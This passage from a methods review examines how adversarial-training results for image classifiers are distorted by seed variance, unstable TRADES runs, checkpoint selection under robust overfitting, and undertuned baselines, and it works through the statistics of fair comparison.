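At most settings, either every run is unstable or almost none is. The seed matters most at the settings in between, such as $\beta = 3$ with a batch size of 256. These runs used a constant learning rate, which is unusual. When the learning rate fell during training, all three runs at $\beta = 1$ were still unstable, but none were at $\beta = 3$ or $\beta = 6$. On CIFAR-10, one run out of six was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none were at the higher values. Six runs are weak evidence that a setting is stable, because a setting with a one in ten chance of instability per run would show none in six runs 53% of the time.

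A mean and standard deviation describe such results badly. Under AutoAttack, the regular runs averaged 20.1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the unstable ones 12.9% with 3.4 points. Combining three regular runs with seven unstable ones gives about 15.1 ± 4.4%. The method works in three runs out of ten and fails to varying degrees in the other seven, but a reader who saw only the combined figures would think it mediocre and rather noisy. The average under PGD is even more misleading. It would be about 26.7%, more than two points above the average of the regular runs, so the failures would look like an improvement.

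Rare failures cause the opposite problem. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that none of a paper's three runs will fail. The paper would then report a small standard deviation that doesn't reflect the main risk.

It is better to report every run, count the failures, and give the mean and spread separately for failed and successful runs. Dropping the failed runs without saying so would be wrong, because anyone who adopts the method will encounter them. A laboratory may instead define its procedure as training, checking with Square Attack, and retraining after a failure. At a failure rate of 70%, this would take an average of 3.3 training runs to get one good network, and the comparison should count all of them. Li and colleagues also propose a repair that takes less computation. Their program checks after each epoch how well the attack still converges and, if it converges poorly,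 adds random noise to the images in the next ten batches. With the seeds that had failed before, AutoAttack accuracy rose to 20.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program called a verifier can prove that no allowed change alters the network's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) report that this share varied widely between seeds. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran a verifier on 100 test images for each. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, while the certified share averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, recognizing frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was 11.8 points.

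Le and Cao then surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness and found that none gave confidence intervals. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, which is less than the deviation across seeds that Le and Cao found on either of their own tasks. They conclude that such gains are unconvincing.

The missing intervals are a fair criticism, but the comparison of sizes involves networks trained in different ways. Le and Cao describe training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and a standard optimizer, and mention no step that makes the networks robust or easier to verify. The papers in their survey develop methods meant to do that. Ordinary training does not control how large a change a network can withstand, so variation between seeds is not surprising. Robust training might reduce or increase this variation, and this experiment cannot show which.

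The choice of limit also makes the deviation larger. When Le and Cao raised the limit on the allowed change from 0.006 to 0.008, the average certified share fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A deviation of 28.9 points at 0.007 could therefore come from networks whose tolerance differs by only about 0.001, or 14%. The same networks would all score near 100% at a much smaller limit and near zero at a much larger one.

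The small test set does not explain the spread on MNIST. With 100 images and a certified share near 54%, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's test with two halves of 50 images, and the correlation between halves was at least 96.6%. Here, seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, so these networks really differed. On the Mars pictures, the correlation ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, depending on the limit. Part of the spread there is probably chance. At one limit the standard deviation was 4.9 points, about what independent errors on 100 images could produce. The correlation estimates are also imprecise because they come from only ten networks. The 95% interval around 31% runs from about −40% to 79%.

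### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds, and that their true averages differ by $\delta$. With $k$ runs of each, the standard error of the measured gap is $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$, and the gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, or above the mean. The requirement is therefore

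$$\delta \ge (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}} \quad\text{or}\quad k \ge 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ points, a gap of half a point requires 6 runs per method, and a gap of 0.2 points requires 36.

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, and the estimate may be too small by chance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial for reinforcement learning, recommends Welch's t-test, which allows for this and lets the two methods have different spreads. The test divides the gap by its standard error, calculated from the measured standard deviations, and the ratio needed for significance is larger when there are few runs. With equal spreads, the threshold is 2.78 for three runs per method and 2.31 for five, instead of 1.96. For planning, the correction adds about one run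 per method. The table gives the corrected number in brackets.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 9 (10) |
| 0.3 points | 2 (3) | 6 (7) | 36 (37) |
| 0.6 points | 6 (7) | 23 (24) | 142 (143) |

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a 0.46-point lead over four runs, which is small enough for seed variance to matter. With four runs per method, a test would reliably detect a gap of that size only if the standard deviation across seeds were about 0.2 points or less.

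Choosing $\sigma$ in advance is the hard part. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests estimating the standard deviation of the difference between the methods from a pilot of about ten seeds. Even with ten runs, the true value could be 1.8 times the estimate, and the comparison would then need more than three times as many runs as the estimate implies. Giving both methods the same seeds probably saves few runs, since training turns even a one-bit difference into a different network.

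The calculation also assumes that results cluster around a single average. For the unstable TRADES setting, where the standard deviation is 4.4 points, it gives about 1,200 runs per method to detect a half-point gap. Fixing the instability or comparing failure rates would be a better use of the computing time.

Small samples can also make equally good methods look different. Colas and colleagues compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each and found a significant lead (p = 0.031), even though the two performed equally well. With a 5% significance threshold, this mistake occurs in one out of twenty comparisons of equal methods. Mistakes are more frequent without a test. If two equally good robust training methods are each run once and $\sigma$ is 0.3 points, one will lead by at least half a point 24% of the time.

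Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often common decision rules go wrong, using variances they had measured on five ordinary learning tasks. One rule accepts a new method if a single run beats the old method by about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement. It accepted about 10% of the methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were better. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false positives to below 5% but raised the share of real improvements missed to about 90%, because most of them were smaller than the threshold.

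They recommend measuring instead how often one run of the new method beats one run of the old. The new method should win at least 75% of these pairings, and its win rate should be statistically distinguishable from 50%. With 50 runs, this rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of real improvements. For normally distributed results with equal spread, winning 75% of pairings corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.3$, that gap is just under 0.3 points, and detecting it takes about 18 runs per method by the formula above.

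## Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

A 200-epoch training run that saves the weights after every epoch produces 200 versions of the network, called checkpoints. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any, but in adversarial training it can be eight points less robust than one from halfway through. The rule for choosing a checkpoint can therefore determine which method appears more robust.

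### The discovery

Rice and colleagues trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) on the test images dropped to 43.2% soon after the first cut, then climbed, and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust error on the training images kept falling throughout. They named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on every image dataset they tried.

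| Images | What the limit applies to | Best robust error | Average of last five epochs | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | each pixel value | 39.0% | 45.6 ± 0.4% | 6.6 points |
| SVHN | total size | 25.2% | 26.4 ± 0.3% | 1.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | each pixel value | 43.2% | 51.4 ± 0.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | total size | 28.4% | 31.1 ± 0.5% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | each pixel value | 71.9% | 78.6 ± 0.4% | 6.7 points |
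| CIFAR-100 | total size | 56.8% | 62.5 ± 0.1% | 5.7 points |
| ImageNet | each pixel value | 62.7% | 85.5 ± 8.9% | 22.8 points |
| ImageNet | total size | 63.0% | 94.8 ± 1.2% | 31.8 points |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the last five epochs of one run, not over seeds. The ImageNet rows come from continuing to train networks that other researchers had released. The curves for these runs were very noisy, so part of the rise there comes from a best checkpoint that scored well by chance.

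Robust overfitting cannot be detected from clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 run with the per-pixel limit, clean error improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that networks classify correctly under attack at their peak but no longer at the end of training, using ten seeds each for PGD adversarial training and TRADES. The networks still classify the unmodified images correctly, but with a smaller margin against small changes. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting is much weaker with a per-pixel limit of 2/255 than with 8/255.

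Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when training uses a one-step attack. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on images the network has not trained on.

### What early stopping did to the lead of TRADES

TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, more than nine points below that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Rice and colleagues took the same architecture and the same 20-step PGD attack, trained with plain PGD adversarial training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the test set, which was 42.3%. TRADES had also relied on an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose from 44.1% at best to 50.6%.

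So the original comparison compared an early checkpoint of one method with a late checkpoint of the other, and most of the lead came from the difference in checkpoints. Any new method now has to beat PGD adversarial training with early stopping.

The TRADES loss may still have an effect. Rice and colleagues compared single runs, chose both checkpoints on the test set, and used a different weight decay from the original TRADES run. Weight decay alone can shift robust accuracy by several points. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with one recipe for both methods and early stopping on held-out images. Under a strong set of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack, TRADES had 51.91% robust accuracy, while PGD adversarial training averaged 50.80% over ten runs, with a standard deviation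 of 0.23 points.

Gowal and colleagues present this as a contradiction of Rice and colleagues, but their own figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the two papers used different attacks. Under a 40-step PGD attack, Gowal and colleagues found TRADES and PGD adversarial training practically tied, at 53.85% and 53.87%. TRADES led only under the stronger attacks, which Rice and colleagues had not used.

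The TRADES figure comes from whichever of two runs did better on the held-out images. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, this selection raises the figure by at most about 0.13 points on average. The remaining gap of about one point is roughly four standard errors from zero. The TRADES loss therefore seems to improve robust accuracy in this recipe, but by much less than the original nine points, and clean accuracy was about two points lower.

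### Four rules for reporting

Researchers use one of four rules to choose which checkpoint to report. In the table below, a validation set is a group of images they set aside from the training data before training starts.

| Rule | What the figure describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | training for the whole schedule | depends on how long training continues past its peak |
| Best on the test set | the highest score that any checkpoint reached | counts luck on the test images as robustness |
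| Best on a validation set | training plus a stopping procedure that others can repeat | needs held-out images and repeated attacks during training |
| Fixed stopping epoch | training for a shorter schedule | somebody had to choose the epoch, possibly by looking at test results |

Even when a training run stops at a fixed epoch, that epoch may have been chosen using earlier test results. The published TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, although the paper describes 100 epochs. When Rice and colleagues trained for all 100, the checkpoint just after the cut performed best on the test set. This doesn't prove that test results guided the choice of epoch, but a reader cannot rule it out. If they did, the effect on the reported figure would be much the same as choosing the best checkpoint on the test set.

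Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 papers and marked only TRADES and the paper by Rice and colleagues as using early stopping. But one of the others ended training only ten epochs after its first learning-rate cut, which also limits robust overfitting, even though it wasn't labeled early stopping. The last checkpoint from such a schedule is hard to compare with one taken a hundred epochs after the cut.

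### Bias from picking the maximum

Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly 50% robust, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, or about 50.6%, as with the best of ten training runs. The extra 0.6 points are due entirely to luck and would disappear on new images.

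Real checkpoints do not have independent errors, because neighbouring ones classify mostly the same images correctly. If the errors of any two of $k$ checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is

$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and $c_k$ the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal draws. The constant is 1.16 for five checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 2.75 for 200. With ten checkpoints and a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls from 0.6 to 0.3 points. This is small beside an eight-point fall from robust overfitting, but many papers claim gains of about that size.

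If both methods have the same number of checkpoints to choose from, and those checkpoints are equally noisy, the selection bias cancels when one method's result is subtracted from the other's. The bias remains when one method has a noisier curve, or when the baseline result comes from a paper that reported its last checkpoint.

A validation set removes this bias because luck on the validation images does not carry over to the test images, but the checkpoint it selects is slightly worse than the best one on the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images while training an 18-layer network. The checkpoint that did best on these images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set, a difference of 20 images out of 10,000.

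The small validation set is enough because it only has to rank checkpoints from one run. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy on 1,000 images is $\sqrt{0.10/1{,}000}$, or one percentage point. This is small enough to detect an eight-point fall. The set cannot reliably rank two checkpoints half a point apart, but choosing the worse one lowers accuracy by only half a point.

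### When the networks themselves fluctuate

In a semi-supervised experiment, Rice and colleagues also trained with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Robust error on the training images levelled off, but robust test error fluctuated between epochs over a range of almost ten points. Robust test error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

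Whether the extra images appear to help depends on how robust error is reported. The average robust error with them is 47.1%, no better than the 46.9% that early stopping achieved without them. But when the best checkpoint on the test set is used in both cases, the extra images cut robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%.

The best checkpoint, with a robust error of 40.2%, is a much better network than the average one. Its error is 1.6 standard deviations below the average, about where the best of ten random draws would fall, but the choice of 10,000 test images gives a standard error of only 0.5 points and so cannot produce swings of 4.3 points. The networks' robustness itself changed from one epoch to the next. The best checkpoint's true error is perhaps a few tenths of a point higher than its measured error.

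Most of the gain from picking the best checkpoint is real here, unlike in the earlier example with ten equal checkpoints, where none of it was. Researchers could get most of this gain by choosing the checkpoint on a validation set, since swings of this size are visible on 1,000 images. Rice and colleagues did not report a validation-chosen result for this run. A careful claim about the procedure would be that training with the extra images and then choosing a checkpoint on held-out data probably gives an error much closer to 40% than to 47%. Someone who trained the same way but kept the last checkpoint could expect an error of about 47%.

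Such fluctuation also occurs outside robust training. In *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, validation accuracy moved by an average of 2.33 points between consecutive epochs, more than the 1.87-point spread among the three best earlier systems.

### Choosing with a weak attack

Running AutoAttack after every epoch would be slow, so researchers usually choose the checkpoint with a short PGD attack. This biases the choice, even when they use a validation set. Let $a_j$ be the accuracy of checkpoint $j$ under the worst allowed change to each image, and $g_j$ the share of images that the network gets right only because PGD misses a harmful change. The PGD score is then $a_j + g_j$, so the checkpoint with the highest score may have a large $g_j$ rather than a large $a_j$.

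If the final test uses the same PGD attack that was used to choose the checkpoint, the reported accuracy will be too high. If it uses AutoAttack, the figure will be sound for that checkpoint, but the method may look worse than it is because a more robust checkpoint was not chosen. A comparison can thus favour the method with less gradient masking during training, even if both methods produce equally robust networks at some point.

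The choice of checkpoint often has only a tiny effect on measured robustness. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the one-step method FGSM-SDI, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 51.94% at an earlier checkpoint to 51.88% at the last, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.31% to 46.34%, a difference of three images.

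It can also be very large, as in the TRADES runs where PGD favoured falsely robust networks. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) chose checkpoints by ten-step PGD on held-out images for more than twenty low-compute training methods. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under ten-step PGD on the test set, the average was 50.7% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so no run can have scored below 46%, and the failure barely showed in the PGD score. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a similar run, which kept a high PGD score on validation images after its robustness on the test set had collapsed.

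Gowal and colleagues advise using strong attacks on the validation set as well as the test set. A compromise that takes less compute is to shortlist a few checkpoints with PGD and run AutoAttack on the validation images only for those.

### Method or recipe

Early stopping works with nearly any training loss, and Pang and colleagues treat it as a default for all methods. It is therefore part of the training setup, and a comparison of two losses should use the same stopping rule for both. The rule should use validation performance rather than a fixed epoch, so that each method stops near its own peak. If one method peaks at epoch 80 and another at 105, stopping both at 80 would favour the first.

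The case is different for methods meant to prevent robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents one, BETA-AT, and reports results for every method at two checkpoints, the best on a validation set and the last. BETA-AT is roughly level with older methods at the best checkpoint and clearly ahead at the last. This supports the claim that BETA-AT removes robust overfitting, but gives little reason to expect it to produce a more robust network than an older method with early stopping.

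Removing the need for early stopping still has some value, because the trainer can then use all the labelled images and skip the attacks on a validation set, but these savings are modest. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that Muon, a newer optimizer, speeds up early training but does not by itself prevent robust overfitting. It recommends using robust accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop.

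Whether a run needs early stopping depends partly on its learning-rate schedule. Rice and colleagues trained with a one-step attack for 50 epochs while the learning rate rose and then fell steadily to zero. The final network had a robust error of 53.2%, slightly lower than the 53.7% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run with sudden cuts in the learning rate. The shorter run didn't need early stopping, but only because they had chosen the number of epochs carefully. With too many epochs, robust overfitting returned.

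### Current practice and weight averaging

Recent papers usually choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, often ten-step PGD. Pan and Yao select it on 1,000 held-out images for each CIFAR set and 2,000 for a reduced version of ImageNet. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also bases early stopping on results from attacked validation images, and uses AutoAttack for the final test. Zhao and colleagues define "best" as the epoch with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD, but they do not specify in their setup whether they measure this on validation or test images.

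Many papers now report results for both the best and the last checkpoint. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Zhao et al., 2024) does this, and explains that the best result represents the highest robustness reached and the last represents the stability of training. It also warns that the last checkpoint can do better under attacks other than PGD. Reporting both lets readers compare methods at the same kind of checkpoint, provided that the best one was not selected on the test set.

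Weight averaging has also become common. The program keeps a second set of weights $\theta'$ alongside the trained weights $\theta$, and after each step it replaces $\theta'$ with $\tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$. Pan and Yao set $\tau = 0.9995$, which spreads most of the average over about the last 2,000 steps, or five epochs in their setting. The averaged network changes slowly, so the exact choice of checkpoint matters less. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points and kept it near its peak for about 25 epochs. However, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged weights also lost robustness as training continued after the learning-rate cut.

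Some newer recipes reduce robust overfitting by adding training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) combined weight averaging with up to 50 million generated images and report that the generated data eliminated robust overfitting. The best and last checkpoints of such a recipe should perform similarly, but comparing it with a method trained only on the original images would confound the effect of the method with that of the added data.

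Averaging can become a confound if only one of the methods being compared uses it. In Pan and Yao's results, PGD adversarial training has 44.33% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.49% with it. The difference is over four times the gain that Gowal and colleagues found, and Pan and Yao do not say whether the two versions differ in anything else. LIET, one of the best low-compute methods in the benchmark, reaches 49.99% with averaging, which is 5.7 points above PGD adversarial training without averaging and half a point below it with averaging.

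## Undertuned baselines and inconsistent training settings

Several other training settings can change robust accuracy by nearly as much as the stopping rule does. A baseline is undertuned if a search as thorough as the one for the new method would have found clearly better settings for it. The reported gap between the two methods then includes the accuracy the baseline lost to poor settings.

### The settings in 21 papers

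In 2020, Pang and colleagues noticed that Rice and colleagues had reported much higher robust accuracy for PGD adversarial training than Mądry and colleagues had, even without early stopping. Both groups used the same method, so the difference had to come from the implementation. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10, reading the code where a paper left them out.

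The papers differed in almost every training setting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Four papers set the coefficient that controls its strength to 0.0001, nine to 0.0002 and eight to 0.0005. Pang and colleagues think 0.0002 became common because Mądry and colleagues had used it. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs.

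*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) had already given some reason to suspect weight decay, which it studied as an alternative to adversarial training. On a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, strong weight decay cut the error under a one-step attack from the 99% reported in earlier work to 64%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to about 4%.

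### What each setting is worth

Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. Their default was 110 epochs of PGD adversarial training with the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128 images. They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. These are their results for WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network.

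| Change from the default | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Batch size 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% | not reported |
| Batch size 512, learning rate four times higher | 86.47% | 55.49% | not reported |
| Adam optimizer | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
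| Batch normalization in eval mode | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |

Weight decay has the largest effect on robustness. Lowering it from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduces accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy stays within 0.3 points. Someone who tuned weight decay for clean accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer the value that gives the most robust network.

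Timing could explain part of this effect. With a lower weight decay, the network learns faster at first, but robust overfitting also begins earlier, so a learning-rate cut at epoch 100 may come too late. To check this, Pang and colleagues moved the cuts to epochs 40 and 45 for the two lower weight decay values. Clean accuracy reached the same level as before, but the networks were still less robust than those trained with a weight decay of 0.0005.

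Batch size and learning rate have to be tuned together. Raising the batch size to 512 lowers accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points if the learning rate stays the same, but also multiplying the learning rate by four recovers 5.3 of those points.

Adam trails the default by 5.7 points under AutoAttack, but Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate for it, so it may itself be undertuned. They limit their conclusion to schedules with sudden learning-rate cuts.

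The last row concerns batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread. In train mode it uses the mean and spread of the current batch, and in eval mode it uses running averages. The papers differed in which mode they used while PGD generated the training images. Across six architectures, switching to eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack changed by between −0.34 and +0.24 points, which could easily be seed noise.

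### A method and a setting in one table

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, so two methods can be compared at two weight decays. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for WRN-34-10, with batch normalization in train mode throughout.

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% | +3.47 points |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | +2.89 points |
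| Effect of the method | +2.22 points | +1.64 points | |

TRADES leads at either weight decay, but the choice of weight decay matters more than the choice of method. With a well-tuned weight decay, PGD adversarial training beats poorly tuned TRADES by 1.25 points, while TRADES beats poorly tuned PGD adversarial training by 5.11. A paper could therefore report anything from a clear loss to a very large gain for TRADES, even if all its measurements were correct.

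Rice and colleagues matched the performance of TRADES by stopping PGD adversarial training early. But they used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the published TRADES network used 0.0002, so weight decay probably accounts for part of the gain.

The four cells appear to be single runs. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds, the method's average effect of 1.9 points has a standard error of 0.3 and is very unlikely to be noise. TRADES's lead shrinks by 0.58 points at the higher weight decay, but the standard error of that change is 0.6, so the table cannot show whether higher weight decay helps PGD adversarial training more than TRADES.

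Pang and colleagues write that the new weight decay gives TRADES about four points under AutoAttack. Six pairs of rows in their results differ only in this setting, and the gains range from 2.0 to 3.8 points, so "about three" would be a better summary. Even so, with this change TRADES, a method from 2019, averaged 53.94% over five seeds, slightly above the 53.74% of the best earlier AutoAttack leaderboard entry trained without extra data.

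### What equal tuning requires

Two methods are equally tuned if the researcher tries the same number of settings for each, searches comparable ranges, and uses the same measure on validation data to choose the best setting for each.

Comparable search ranges are the hardest condition to meet. In *Show Your Work*, a paper on reporting in language research, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out that giving each method the same number of trials can still be unfair when the methods have different settings to search. Experience also narrows the range for a popular method, and the size of this advantage is hard to measure. A researcher can start the search for PGD adversarial training near 0.0005 but has no such guide for a new loss function.

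Researchers should choose training settings by measuring robustness under the threat model in their claim. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) examined two kinds of attack that do not need access to a network's weights. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the altered image on a different network. Raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against query attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly submits images to the target network and uses its outputs. A baseline tuned for one of these attacks could be badly tuned for the other.

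*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) shows how many decisions go into tuning methods equally. It compares PGD-style adversarial training with TRADES on 40 pretrained networks and six small image collections, and tunes every combination of method, network and collection separately. Each search gets 140 minutes of computing time rather than a fixed number of trials, because the largest networks have nearly twenty times as many weights as the smallest. Slower networks therefore get fewer trials. Each search minimizes the method's own training loss on validation images, so the two methods are tuned on different measures.

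The study fixes the TRADES weight $\beta$ at 1, on the grounds that PGD-style training has no such setting and that tuning $\beta$ would give TRADES an unfair advantage. This is debatable, because anyone who uses TRADES can tune $\beta$, which can change robust accuracy by several points. TRADES still ranked higher overall, and that result is more convincing because it was achieved without tuning. On attention-based networks the two methods performed equally well, so tuning $\beta$ might have changed the result there.

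Researchers can also make tuning unequal on purpose, in favour of the baselines. *SORA* (2026), a paper on low-compute adversarial training, uses the same settings for its own method on all datasets and networks but adjusts the baselines where necessary. For many baselines, the search for settings took at least as long as it did for the new method. Dodge and colleagues explain why this design is sound. If the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, giving it a larger budget would not reverse the result, whereas a win for the method with the larger budget could be due to the method, the budget or both.

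### When shared settings favour one side

A simpler policy is to train every method with the same settings. This stops differences in training settings from contributing to the reported gap, but it can still favour one method. Suppose methods A and B both reach 52% at best, A with a weight decay of 0.0002 and B with 0.0005, and each loses two points at the other's best value. If both are trained with 0.0002, A looks two points better, and the ranking reverses at 0.0005.

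The risk is greatest when the shared settings come from the new method. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) keeps most of the baselines' original settings but trains them with the proposed method's learning rate, batch size and weight decay. If the researchers chose those three values to suit the new method, sharing them gives it an advantage. If they took them from a standard recipe, the comparison is fairer, though that recipe was probably developed for PGD adversarial training.

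Pan and Yao use one recipe for more than twenty methods, including weight averaging and label smoothing, which trains the network towards less confident answers. They argue that these additions cannot favour any method because every method receives them, but this is true only if the additions help every method equally. NuAT, for example, was the most robust of the low-compute methods on CIFAR-10, at 50.10% under AutoAttack, but fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where the best low-compute method reached 26.64%. Pan and Yao attribute this to instability in NuAT. Another possible explanation is that NuAT needs different settings on CIFAR-100, and a benchmark with one recipe cannot distinguish the two.

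Training every method with a shared recipe $R$ estimates $\Delta(R)$, the effect of changing only the method, which suits a claim about a component. Tuning each method separately compares them at their own best recipes, which matters more to someone deciding which procedure to adopt. A paper can report both comparisons, and a method that wins both has a much stronger case.

### Expected best-of-k performance

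Reporting only the best result hides how many settings the researcher tried. Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the result that one should expect after $k$ trials, for every $k$ up to the number actually run. Let $V$ be the validation score of a randomly chosen setting. The best of $k$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if all $k$ scores are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^k$. The expected best score is therefore

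$$\mathbb{E}[V_k^*] = \sum_v v\left[P(V \le v)^k - P(V < v)^k\right]$$

Suppose a laboratory picks one of the survey's three weight decays at random for each trial of PGD adversarial training, and each weight decay always gives its AutoAttack result above (46.43%, 48.72% or 52.19%). With two trials, the best score is 52.19% with probability 5/9, 48.72% with probability 3/9 and 46.43% with probability 1/9, for an average of 50.4%.

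| Trials | Expected best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% |
| 2 | 50.4% |
| 3 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 51.7% |
| 10 | 52.1% |

If the laboratory runs ten tuning trials for its own method and one for the baseline, it should expect a three-point lead even if the two methods are identical. Unlike the gain from picking a lucky seed, this lead would persist on new images, because the tuned network's weight decay makes it more robust.

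Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials, $k$, reveals such cases by letting readers compare two methods at the same $k$. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network on a task that classifies film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression scored higher for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network scored higher for larger budgets. A paper that gave either method only a few trials could have named the wrong winner for readers with more computing time.

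Researchers do not know the distribution of $V$ and have to estimate it from their own trials. The obvious estimate puts the observed scores into the formula, but Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that it is too low on average for any $k$ above 1. The formula allows the same trial to count twice, which wastes a draw. They instead average the maximum over all groups of $k$ different trials. With $B$ trials whose scores, from lowest to highest, are $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(B)}$, this gives

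$$\hat{U}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{B}{k}}\, v_{(j)}$$

If the three scores above were a sample from a much larger range of settings, the old estimate for two trials would be 50.4% and the corrected one 51.0%. The error can change a ranking. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 trials for each of two text classifiers, the old estimate on average ranked the worse one higher at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

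The corrected estimate still depends on which settings the search happened to try. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search data and got different answers about whether one text classifier ever overtakes the other. They therefore add confidence bands, computed by bounding $P(V \le v)$ and raising the bounds to the power $k$. As a tentative rule, they call the evidence for a difference strong if the two bands do not overlap over a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimate, and weak if only one does.

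All of this assumes random search. If a researcher adjusts settings by hand after looking at each result, the trials are not independent draws and the formulas do not apply. For small networks, running the trials takes substantial but not prohibitive compute. Lourie and colleagues used 48 trials per model in their main example. Pan and Yao's PGD adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 took just under two hours each, so 48 trials would take about four days on one graphics processor.

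### Re-tests of published gains

Researchers in several fields have repeated old comparisons with better-tuned baselines. Dodge and colleagues cite a large re-test of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and studies of text labelling and automated network design. These studies found that the competing methods performed comparably and that none clearly beat the baselines.

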